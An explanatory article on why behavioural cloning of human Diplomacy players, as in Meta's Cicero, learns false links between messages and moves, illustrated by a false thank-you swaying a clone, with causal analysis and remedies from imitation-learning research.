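# Why imitating human players fails in games of negotiation: false links between messages and moves, and how planners guard against them

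## What is behavioural cloning, and why do negotiating game agents use it?

Behavioural cloning trains an agent on records of human play. The agent predicts what a person did in a recorded situation, and training adjusts it until its predictions fit the records. Developers use the method in games where players must cooperate, because it gives an agent the habits of the people it will play with. But the agent also copies misleading patterns. When players negotiate, certain messages tend to come with certain moves, and the agent learns the pairing whether or not the message affects the move.

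Researchers ran into this problem between 2019 and 2022, while building agents for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. The best known is Cicero, which a team at Meta presented in December 2022 (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). The Diplomacy agents are far behind the systems of 2026, but they are still of interest because the problem came to light in them.

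### The game

Seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres. A player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and wins by controlling 18. Many games end in a draw, and researchers then usually give each player a share of the win in proportion to the square of the number of centres held. The seven shares add up to 100%, so players of equal skill average 1/7, or about 14.3%. Researchers compare nearly every result in this field with that figure.

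Each turn begins with private talks between pairs of players, who can promise anything, but their promises are not binding. All players then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs more support than the defence has.

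Support works only if it matches the supported order exactly. Suppose Austria wants to move an army from Vienna to Bohemia, and Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to support that move. If Austria sends the army elsewhere, Italy has wasted a unit for the turn. Players therefore spend most of their talk agreeing on exact joint plans, and a player who is wrong about what a neighbour has agreed to do ends up in a worse position.

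Much of the research before Cicero used "no-press" Diplomacy, a variant without talk in which players can signal only through their moves. An action in Diplomacy is a full set of orders, one for each unit. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that even in this variant, a player often has more than 10^20 legal actions in a turn.

### What a clone learns

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. Write π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. Behavioural cloning takes N recorded pairs of situation and human action and looks for the policy with the smallest cross-entropy loss:

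loss = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A record adds about 0.7 to the sum if the policy gave probability 0.5 to the move the person made, and about 4.6 if it gave that move 0.01. Training reduces the sum, so it pushes probability towards whatever people did. The formula has no term for winning or for the person's reasons.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, treat behavioural cloning as an ordinary classification task, with the game state as input and a distribution over actions as output. The method is still in wide use. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning from October 2026, gives the same objective, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that operate web pages, where the copied actions are text.

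For Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues had 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included dialogue, with almost 13 million messages in total. With this data, the situation s can include both the board and the conversation so far. A clone that uses both is a dialogue-conditional model, so changing a message may change its prediction of the next move.

One use for a clone is to play the game, usually with modest results. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that clones in chess, Go and Diplomacy play worse than the people they imitate. The other use is to forecast what people will do and give the forecast to a planner.

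A planner is a procedure that chooses actions by predicting what the others will do and comparing the expected outcomes. It cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it relies on a value function, a learned estimate of the final score a player can expect from a given position. Against a fixed prediction of the other players, the policy that scores highest is the best response. In symbols, with π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except player i, a policy πᵢ* is a best response if

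Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) = max over πᵢ of Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

Planning makes agents much stronger. DipNet, an imitation agent from 2019, averaged 0.8% when it played against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that runs a one-step search on top of models learned from human games. A single SearchBot playing against six copies of DipNet averaged 49.4%. But a planner picks the best response to what it predicts the other players will do, so its choice may be poor if the prediction is wrong, and in these agents much of that prediction comes from the clone.

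### Why an agent cannot simply teach itself

The strongest programs for chess and Go learned without records of human games. They used self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself and improves from the results. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) explains why this works in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy also guarantees the best possible worst-case result, however the opponent plays.

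Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to show how an unexpected human move can help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for a reward of 3 but gets 7 because the human errs. In the cooperative tree, the agent aims for a joint reward of 8, but the human does not take the matching branch and both end up with 1.

Human error is only part of the problem, because a cooperative game can also have several conventions, each stable once everybody follows it. For example, traffic works whether everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two conventions incompatible if a player who follows one among people who follow the other is no longer in equilibrium. They trained ten agents at a time in a simple traffic game and found that separate training runs settled on different sides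 of the road. Agents scored well with the partners they had trained with and worse with agents from a run that had settled on the other side. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses the same kind of test, a table of scores for every pairing of separately trained policies, to find out which conventions a population contains. Conventions can be very small. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives the example of a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where self-play may produce an agent that expects its partner to bring onions from the right-hand side.

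Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in Diplomacy by training an agent, DORA, entirely without human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game without talk, one DORA among six SearchBots averaged 11.0%, below an equal share of one seventh. One SearchBot among six DORAs did far worse, at 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs were also tested, each playing alone against six copies of the other, and they averaged 7.5% and 3.2%. Neither had learned from human games, so a clash with human habits can't explain these low scores. The likely cause is that two allies must agree on which unit attacks and which supports. Either choice works, and each run had apparently settled such choices in its own way.

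The results against people are less stark. In a 200-game tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) organised, DORA averaged 13%, with a standard error of 3 points, and came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. That is roughly an equal share, so self-play alone had produced a mediocre but not hopeless partner for humans. Agents that drew on human data did better. An approximate best response to a human clone averaged 23%, and two agents that planned under a penalty for deviating from the clone (a method called piKL) averaged 26% and 27%.

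These results all come from play without conversation. The gap should widen when players can talk freely, because nothing would lead an agent that had only ever talked to itself to use English. Earlier negotiation experiments support this, since self-play agents completed their tasks in a language that people could not interpret.

### What human data supplies

An agent can learn from human records which of the many workable conventions its partners follow, and surprisingly few records may be enough. When Lerer and Peysakhovich added a small sample of observed moves to self-play, their agents learned to drive on the same side of the road as their partners. Agents that imitated the same sample without self-play did not drive well, so the skill came from self-play.

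Carroll and colleagues got a similar result in Overcooked with about 16 recorded human games for each kitchen layout. They cloned one half of the records and trained an agent by reinforcement learning to work with that clone. They cloned the other half to stand in for a human partner. The agent did much better with this stand-in than self-play agents did, and a plain clone mostly scored in between. Trials with real people showed the same pattern, but less strongly. When the researchers gave a planner the first clone as its model and paired it with the second, it could do much worse than with a correct model. The planner relied fully on its forecast of its partner's moves, so the agents could get stuck when the forecast was wrong.

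In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how faithfully a clone keeps the conventions of its source. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. They compared how often played cards failed with how often they would be expected to fail if hints carried only their literal content. The difference, in percentage points, shows how much extra meaning the players conveyed.

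A clone trained on 1,700 human games did very well on the most common convention, playing one's newest card right after a hint about its colour, with a margin of 59.9 points. Skilled humans also use colour hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. In those situations, the humans' margin was 61.3 points, while the clone's was −5.7, with an interval that included zero. These plays make up only about 1% of the records, so the clone could look human on average despite losing this distinctive part of human play. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of an artificial player kept more of its conventions as the data grew, so a much larger set of human games might preserve the rare ones too.

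### Drift, and a different kind of error

The best-known weakness of cloning is that its errors compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard account in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a clone errs with probability ε at each step in situations that the human demonstrator visited. One error can take it to a situation the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to copy and, in the worst case, gets every remaining step wrong. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of mistakes can then grow as T²ε rather than Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the clone, has the expert choose actions for the situations it reaches, and adds those choices to the training data.

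Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that using the logarithmic loss given above can avoid this worst case. The shortfall then grows at most in proportion to T, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and a single policy that the learner can represent covers all steps. If experts vary their actions, as Diplomacy players must to stay unpredictable, the shortfall can again grow with the square of T unless mistakes are recoverable.

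Learning a false link between message and move is a separate fault from drift. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) shows both kinds of fault in simulated robots that walk through mazes. Clones restricted to inputs that bear on the expert's choices still drifted. They reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one, and 30.8% with a humanoid robot on a still longer task. Other imitators used every available input, including a compass that wind disturbed. In the training data, the compass reading was correlated with the expert's turns. Once the wind changed, that correlation no longer held, and the imitators almost never reached the goal.

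Researchers disagree about how often the second fault is separate from drift. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a cloned driver that treats the brake light on the dashboard, an effect of braking, as a reason to brake. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reply that many such cases are drift, and that enough varied data will correct the clone if the records contain everything that influenced the driver. They make an exception for cases where something outside the records influenced both the input and the action, because no amount of data then removes the error.

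Diplomacy players usually thank each other for agreeing because they have agreed. If another player thanks a clone for an agreement it never made, the clone may move as if it had agreed. A single false message caused this kind of error in a test on a clone from the Cicero project. The error can occur even if the clone has made no earlier mistakes and the board position is common in human games. Another player's message creates the unfamiliar situation, because false thanks are rare in the records. Bakhtin and colleagues cite such spurious correlations between dialogue and actions as a particular reason why pure cloning is brittle.

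## How did one false message change a cloned player's move?

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the false message on a dialogue-conditional model, the kind Cicero uses to forecast other players' moves. In separate simulated games, they found that clones treated a player better simply because that player sent more messages.

### The model

The model is a version of BART-large, a transformer originally trained to restore damaged passages of ordinary text. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it further on the webDiplomacy games that included dialogue, first to predict the next message in a conversation and then to predict the orders players entered at the end of the turn.

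Training a model to predict messages before training it on moves improved its predictions. The team used the same method for a related model that inferred which moves a recorded message referred to, and checked it against 194 messages they had labelled by hand. The predictions contained the labelled orders 87% of the time when training on moves started from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages, compared with 77% when it started from plain BART.

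The model's input is text listing the conversation so far, recent orders, the units and supply centres on the board, the game's settings and the player's rating from 1 to 5. It outputs a string of orders, such as "F ION TUN", which sends a fleet from the Ionian Sea to Tunis. A prediction made from England's point of view uses only the messages that England sent or received.

The cloned player therefore uses a message in its prediction the same way it uses the position of a fleet. The input shows who sent the message, but not whether the message is true.

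### False thanks

In the test position, England has made its opening moves and can carry an army overseas by fleet. The model assigns a probability of about 94% to orders that take the army to Norway, a natural next step after that opening. Russia would much prefer the army to land in Belgium. The researchers then add one message from Russia to England: "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now assigns a probability of 85% to a convoy to Belgium.

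The army cannot go to both places, so the probability of a convoy to Belgium was at most about 6% before the message. After the message, the odds of that convoy rose from no better than 6:94 to about 85:15, roughly a ninetyfold increase, though nothing on the board had changed.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the model predicts the move because such thanks rarely appear in the records without an agreement. Meta AI's announcement of the agent, *CICERO* (2022), gives a plainer example. If a player tells a clone, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!", the clone might move the unit even if leaving Paris is a clear blunder.

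The paper offers this explanation as a hypothesis, based on one position that the researchers chose as an illustration. One example does not show how often false thanks would work. The example is also milder than the one about Paris, because England often has good reasons to convoy an army to Belgium. Russia's message moved the model from one sensible plan to another that suited Russia better.

It is also unclear which part of the message changed the move. Perhaps any mention of Belgium would have raised the probability of going there. Comparing the false thanks with a plain request to go to Belgium would help separate the effect of the thanks from the effect of mentioning Belgium.

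Indirect evidence suggests that the model responds to signs of agreement more generally. When the team labelled recorded messages with moves, they added two invented lines after each message, in which both players confirmed they had entered their orders. This raised the share of predictions that contained the hand-labelled orders from 87% to 93%. The invented lines helped because they made the model predict the moves the players were discussing. The model responded in a similar way to Russia's message, but that message brought in a plan that nobody had discussed.

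A fault like this is hard to see in an ordinary accuracy score. Suppose false thanks appear in one of every 10,000 recorded situations, and the person ignores them and goes to Norway. If the model assigned the remaining 15% probability to Norway, its loss in that situation is 1.9 instead of 0.06. This raises the average loss over all 10,000 situations by about 0.0002.

Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, argued in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), that average accuracy is the wrong way to judge a model of people. He described a model that predicts a driver perfectly 99% of the time and otherwise expects the driver to go off a bridge. He would rather have a model that is right 98% of the time and otherwise gets the driver's choice of blinker wrong. Brown also warned that people adapt and look for exploits. A Diplomacy player who learned that false thanks worked could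 send them every turn, and the situation would no longer be rare.

### More messages, better scores

The simulated games tested a broader link between talk and cooperation. In each pairing, one agent played against six identical opponents, which were either clones or copies of Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues ran 280 games per pairing, 40 with the single agent playing each of the seven powers. The clones chose both their moves and the plans they wrote messages about by imitating highly rated players.

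Cicero has a separate model that determines whether it writes to another player and how long it waits first. For some of the games, the researchers overrode the waiting time so that any message Cicero would have sent during the turn went out after 15 seconds. Cicero sent about four times as many messages per game but planned its moves the same way.

The table gives the single agent's average score. An equal share is 14.3%, and the reported uncertainties are all below 2 percentage points. A dash means no result was reported for that pairing.

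| Single agent | Against six clones | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending more messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero without intents or any filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% | – |
| Cicero, neither sending nor using messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Clone | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Clone, sending more messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Clone, sending no messages | 1.1% | – |

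Cicero raised its share of the total score from about a third to half by sending more messages, which left each of the six clones with about 8%. Against six copies of itself, sending more messages raised its score by 1.4 points, with an uncertainty of 1.2.

The clone's own results are clearer evidence because a clone does no planning. It picked its moves the same way whether it talked a little or a lot. Yet more talk raised its score from 14.3% to 23.6% against other clones, but only from 4.5% to 4.8% against Ciceros.

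Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to a correlation in the records of human games. Players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well on the board, often because they are already allies. The clones learned to be friendly towards anyone who wrote to them a lot, so an agent could win their cooperation just by sending many messages.

Some of this link may be real, since talking helps people coordinate. The top 5% of rated players on webDiplomacy sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average, and the team thinks less experienced players miss chances to coordinate. Communication also helped somewhat between Ciceros. A Cicero that neither sent messages nor used the ones it received scored about 4 points less against six ordinary Ciceros. Against six clones, it lost about 21 points. Neither figure measures the value of communication among people, but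 the difference shows how much that value depends on the opponents.

### Clones as test opponents

The clones responded to the number of messages, but not to their quality. Cicero normally writes each message to fit an intent, which is the moves it plans to make and those it has in mind for the recipient. It then discards messages that look like nonsense. Two expert players, both members of the team, compared messages written with and without intents in 126 situations, without knowing which model wrote which. They judged 93% of the messages with intents to be consistent with the agent's plan and 37% to be high quality. For messages without intents, the figures were 83% and 29%.

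Cicero's intents and filters showed no benefit against clones. Cicero scored 35.5% without intents or filters and 35.8% without the nonsense filters, compared with 32.0% for the full system. These differences are too small to establish that removing the components improved the score, but there is no sign that it lowered the score. Removing the filters also let Cicero send more messages. In its games with people, the nonsense filters rejected about 53% of the dialogue model's messages.

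A version of Cicero that sent more messages and had neither intents nor filters scored 52.0% against clones, the highest such score in the experiment. A developer who tuned the agent against clones would therefore have removed the parts that improved its messages. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that games against cloned opponents may not be a reliable way to evaluate changes to an agent's dialogue.

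Copies of Cicero are not much better for this purpose. Extra messages did not sway them, but a Cicero without intents or filters did as well against them (14.5%) as the full system did. This is likely because Cicero models only how a message affects the current turn's moves, not how it affects a relationship over the rest of the game. A person who receives a nonsensical message may ask for an explanation or look for another ally.

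The clones were more useful for testing strategy. When the team replaced Cicero's value function with one learned only from human games, its score fell from 32.0% to 25.8% against clones and from 14.3% to 8.2% against Ciceros. Tests against clones can evidently rank two planners correctly and still give misleading results about dialogue.

Testing dialogue properly is slow because it requires people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used two dozen games and more than 200 hours of human play to assess how Cicero communicates. Cicero's original 40 league games can't isolate the effect of message volume because the agent used the 15-second rule in all of them.

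Developers of customer-service and coding agents face a similar problem, because they often test an agent with a language model playing the user. These simulated users are usually general models following instructions, so their faults may not come from imitating human records. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on retail tasks such as returning an order. Changing only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

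They then had people in the United States do some of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with real ones 39.0% of the time. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Part of that last increase is expected, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and a score of zero can only go up. The simulated customers were also more polite than the real ones and asked more questions.

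The available methods for checking simulated users before use miss many faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent over the others. They then tested evaluation methods from three earlier studies. Each study's methods caught five or six of the faults, and none caught the favouritism. The combined scores ranked users who approved broken work above the unaltered ones. Their own new measures caught all ten faults, but they had designed these measures in response to the gaps they found in the others.

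## Why does supervised learning mistake a sign of agreement for its cause?

A clone trained on human games learns how often a move followed a message. That can differ from how often the move would follow if somebody sent the message on purpose, because something else, such as an agreement, may have led to both the message and the move.

### Observing a message and sending one on purpose

Let G stand for an agreement between two players, m for a message in which one thanks the other for agreeing, and a for the agreed move. An agreement makes both the thanks and the move more likely, so statisticians call G a confounder. The thanks has no effect of its own on the move, because the player who receives it already knows whether there was an agreement. A causal diagram therefore has arrows from G to m and from G to a, but none between m and a.

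P(a | m) is the probability of the move in situations where a player happened to send thanks. P(a | do(m)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of the move if someone makes the player send thanks, whether or not there is an agreement. In the diagram, this intervention removes only the arrow from G to m.

The difference can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that players reach an agreement in 30% of situations. They make the move 95% of the time if they have agreed and 5% of the time if they haven't. They send thanks in 20% of situations with an agreement and 0.2% of those without one.

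A record of 10,000 situations then contains 3,000 agreements, and thanks follow 600 of them. Thanks also appear in 14 of the 7,000 situations without an agreement. The move follows in 570 of the 600 cases and in about one of the 14, so the probability of the move given thanks, P(a | m), is 571/614, or about 0.93.

Now suppose someone sends thanks in all 10,000 situations. The players still act on what they agreed:

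P(a | do(m)) = P(G) × P(a | m, G) + P(not G) × P(a | m, not G) = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32

Russia's false thanks to England is a more extreme case, because Russia knows there is no agreement when it sends the message. With these numbers, a human recipient would make the move 5% of the time, while a clone that relied on the thanks would give it a probability of 93%.

If the sender behaves like the senders in the records, 93% is the correct forecast for someone who sees only the thanks. It also gives the lowest cross-entropy loss, so training has not failed in the ordinary sense.

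The formula for P(a | do(m)) also shows that, to do better, a learner must be able to tell which situations contain an agreement and must have records of thanks sent without one. The agreement may be hidden from a clone. Even if it is visible in the conversation, the records may contain too few cases of thanks without an agreement to show that only the agreement matters.

### When the agreement is hidden

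*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the hidden case with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

The model forecasts the expert well. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

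The trouble starts when the model chooses a box itself. It picks box 1 or box 2 at random, since each has a probability of 1/2. In the records, a prize followed every choice, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. Its real chance is one half:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew its location. The model chooses without that information, so its own choice is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating it as evidence a self-delusion.

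Over many steps, the mistake can reinforce itself. In another of their examples, an expert plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

An imitator doesn't know which machine is best and starts by giving each a 20% chance. Suppose it picks machine 3 and treats the choice as if the expert had made it. Its estimate of the chance that machine 3 is best rises to 60% before the machine has paid out anything. If the machine then fails to pay, the estimate falls only to 33%, still above the initial 20%. An imitator that didn't count its own choice as evidence would lower its estimate to 8% after the same failure.

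Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs for each kind of imitator. The imitators that counted their own choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and two of the three settled on a wrong machine. All three that treated their choices as interventions were playing mostly the best machine by the end.

Negotiation records would have the same gap if players made their agreements by telephone, because the records would contain the thanks and the moves but not the agreements. Thanks would then be the best available clue to what the players had decided, and a clone could not learn from the records alone that the thanks had no effect on the moves. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the performance guarantees for cloning hold only if the imitator sees what the expert saw.

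### When the records lack exceptions

A clone can also go wrong when no relevant information is hidden from it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* tested this on two simulated control tasks, driving a weak car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop, and on three Atari games. For each task, the researchers trained two clones with identical networks on the same demonstrations. One saw only the ordinary state of the task, while the other also saw the expert's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number on the screen.

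Both clones predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they hadn't been trained on. But when they took control, the clone with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or never caught up. In Pong, it played worse than the other clone even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

The extra input hurt because experts often repeat their previous action, so a clone can lower its loss by learning to copy that action. This does no harm while the expert supplies the previous action. Once the clone is playing, the previous action is its own, so it repeats its mistakes too.

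The same pattern appeared in a more realistic driving experiment from 2019, in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than a clone that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99 (lower is better). When driving, however, it covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, averaging 6.5 compared with 3.4. Results varied widely between runs, but the number of times someone had to intervene also more than doubled.

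In Pong, the ball and both paddles are on the screen, so the clone has the information it needs to play well. It fails because the previous action and the ball's position usually predict the same next action. Only the moments when the expert changes direction show which one the expert is following. Similarly, if players almost never send thanks without an agreement, few examples show whether their next move depends on the thanks or the agreement.

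### Which explanation fits the false thanks?

A lack of exceptions fits England's case better. The clone's input included the messages England had sent and received, which is where players in an online game make their agreements. A clone that checked those messages for an agreement would have found none and left its forecast for Norway unchanged.

Hidden causes may still have contributed. Players are often vague, and an answer like "sounds good" can mean yes or maybe. If one player then thanks the other, the thanks help an observer work out how the two understood each other. A clone that learned to use thanks as this kind of evidence has learned something useful, but it then applies the lesson where there was no agreement.

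Hidden causes probably matter more for the link between the number of messages and cooperation, because players may trust each other for reasons that never appear in the chat, such as earlier games.

One could test the explanation for the false thanks by adding an explicit refusal from England before Russia's message. If the forecast still changed to Belgium, the refusal would rule out a hidden agreement as the reason. If it stayed with Norway, the clone would be using clear evidence about agreements, and the original error would have more to do with ambiguity.

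Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, distinguish misleading inputs that the imitator can see from causes that it can't, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats both as hidden confounding. In the example of the dashboard brake light, it counts the hazard on the road as the hidden cause, since the hazard makes the driver brake and so turns on the light. That description is workable, but it obscures a practical difference, because more data affects the two problems differently.

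If the agreement is hidden, more data of the same kind cannot remove the bias. Ortega and colleagues point out that the bias would remain even if the records contained every possible sequence of actions and results, because none of them would show the hidden fact. They describe learning a reliable policy from such records alone as an open problem.

If the agreement is visible, more data brings more exceptions, but in the same proportion. Whether there are 10,000 records or 10 million, errors on these rare cases barely raise the average loss, so training does little to favor a clone that looks for the agreement until it has corrected almost all other errors. If the records contain no exceptions, adding more such records doesn't help.

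Testing on data from the same source will not reveal the fault either. Tagor and colleagues found that, as long as the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, the imitators that used the compass did about as well as the others, and sometimes slightly better.

### Who chose the message?

According to Ortega and colleagues, an agent that both acts and observes should treat its own outputs as interventions and whatever comes from outside as ordinary evidence. In their imagined language example, a restaurant assistant breaks this rule. It says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, and after a customer corrects it, it gives the same answer again because it has taken its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu.

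Under this rule, England's clone was right to treat Russia's thanks as evidence, because the message came from outside the clone. But it wrongly assumed that Russia behaved like the senders in the records. The table shows what happens in the invented example when senders change how often they send thanks without an agreement. The recipients are people, who act only on what they have agreed.

| Thanks sent when there is no agreement | Thanks that follow a real agreement | Recipient makes the move after thanks |
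|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of the time (as in the records) | 98% | 93% |
| 2% | 81% | 78% |
| 20% | 30% | 32% |
| Always | 8% | 12% |

A clone trained on the original records still forecasts 93% in every row. If it accounted for the sender's new habits, it could still use the message as evidence and forecast correctly. In the last row, thanks would then be a sign that there was no agreement.

A different problem arises when an agent chooses its own messages. Suppose an agent playing Russia uses the clone to predict how a human England would respond to false thanks. The clone forecasts a convoy to Belgium, and the agent plans around it. But the agent knows there is no agreement, and sending the message doesn't create one. A better estimate of other senders' honesty wouldn't help, because the agent is the sender. For its own situation, it needs P(a | do(m)), which is 5% in the example.

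This false link therefore makes the agent easy to manipulate when it receives messages and leads it to overestimate its influence when it sends them.

### Why a trusting recipient weakens the link

The sender's habits in the table depend on how recipients respond. Economists study this dependence in models of cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a sender knows a fact and sends a message about it, and a recipient then acts in a way that affects both of them.

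Suppose the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The recipient wants to act on the true number, while the sender wants the recipient to act on a number 0.1 higher. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the number the recipient acts on and the number they wanted. If the recipient believed every report, the sender would add 0.1 to each one, and the reports would be false.

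In the most informative equilibrium of this game, the sender conveys only whether the number is above or below 0.3. At exactly 0.3, the sender would like an action of 0.4. The recipient responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, which are equally far from 0.4, so the sender has no reason to shift the boundary. If the sender wanted the recipient to aim too high by 0.25 or more, the sender could not convey anything in equilibrium.

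In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) ask whether a speaker would want a statement believed only when it is true. When two allies gain only if they attack the same province, their messages about where they are going pass this test. Russia's message of thanks fails it because Russia wants the army in Belgium whether or not England has agreed to send it there.

Yet even though the players' interests conflict, thanks are a very reliable sign of agreement in the invented records, because people know what they have agreed to. In the example, a human who is falsely thanked for a move makes it 5% of the time, exactly as often as one who is sent no message. In a real game, false thanks may also make the recipient trust the sender less, and few players send it.

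The clone is vulnerable to false thanks because it learns from games in which they didn't work. Once a clone replaces the human recipient, false thanks succeed 93% of the time. Because the clone relies on the link between thanks and real agreements, a sender who notices has every reason to send false thanks more often, which then breaks the link.

Retraining on new games may correct the error, depending on who receives the messages. If people still receive them, the new records will contain many false thanks that nobody acted on, and the clone can learn from those. If clones receive them, they will often make the move, so the new records will seem to confirm that thanks lead to moves, which is true among clones. Ortega and colleagues warn of a similar loop in language models, where training on a model's own output reinforces its mistakes.

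### Remedies from causal imitation learning

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing cases. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, the researchers trained a single network that could act while ignoring any chosen set of inputs. They then searched for the right set to ignore, either by letting the network play and recording its score or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the network's action depended on which set it ignored.

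Playing for a score worked well. After tens of trial episodes on the two control tasks, the clone performed nearly as well as one that had never seen the distracting input. Asking the expert also helped on those tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for the car and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. But this approach did not work for the Atari games. Both methods depend on dividing the input into separate factors, and results got worse when the researchers mixed the factors.

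Analysing the recordings alone was not enough to find the causes. In the car task, the misleading input shared as much information with the expert's action as the real causes did. A standard check tests whether an input still helps to predict the action once the previous step is known. None of the inputs did, because the previous step and the laws of motion had already determined the car's new state, so the check wrongly suggested that the expert was responding to none of them.

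To collect the missing cases in Diplomacy, researchers would have to send people false thanks, in real or staged games, and record what they do. Even a modest number of these records would be useful because they are nearly absent from ordinary play. Researchers would have to repeat this for each kind of message they suspected, and they would be deceiving the players.

If the records already contain a few exceptions, training can use them more often. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recorded games in which misleading patterns were common and exceptions rare. Their agents learned to estimate the value of actions rather than only imitate them. The researchers trained several copies of the value estimate and drew more often on records where their estimates differed more. This reduced the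 confusion with much less training than ordinary sampling needed. The method needs no list of suspicious cues, but it does need records that contradict them. The invented example has 14 such records per 10,000.

Another approach is to identify which inputs the clone should use. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people looked while they played. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) has a robot's control network learn which parts of its input to use. The method cannot try every combination of 153,600 image features, so its search may not find the right one. Neither method is easy to apply to conversation. A player reads a message of thanks even if it has no influence on their move, so a recording of their gaze would not rule it out as a cause.

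With a correct causal diagram, researchers can work out which inputs are safe. Tagor and colleagues choose inputs that block every non-causal connection between the action and the final result, and leave out the compass. They combine this with two learning methods that let the imitator practise in the simulator, so it can also recover from drift. On average, these imitators achieved about 90% of the expert's success rate. In the large maze, one of them reached the goal in 58.9% of attempts, compared with 55.9% for the expert.

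The method assumes that the diagram is correct, that influences last only a limited number of steps, and that the same causal structure holds at every step. These assumptions suit a simulated robot better than a negotiation. A betrayal in the first year of a Diplomacy game may still affect a decision several game years later. The compass is also easy to remove because its only effect is to mislead. A false thank-you, however, appears in the same conversation as offers and warnings that do change people's moves, so a clone that ignored the conversation would miss those too.

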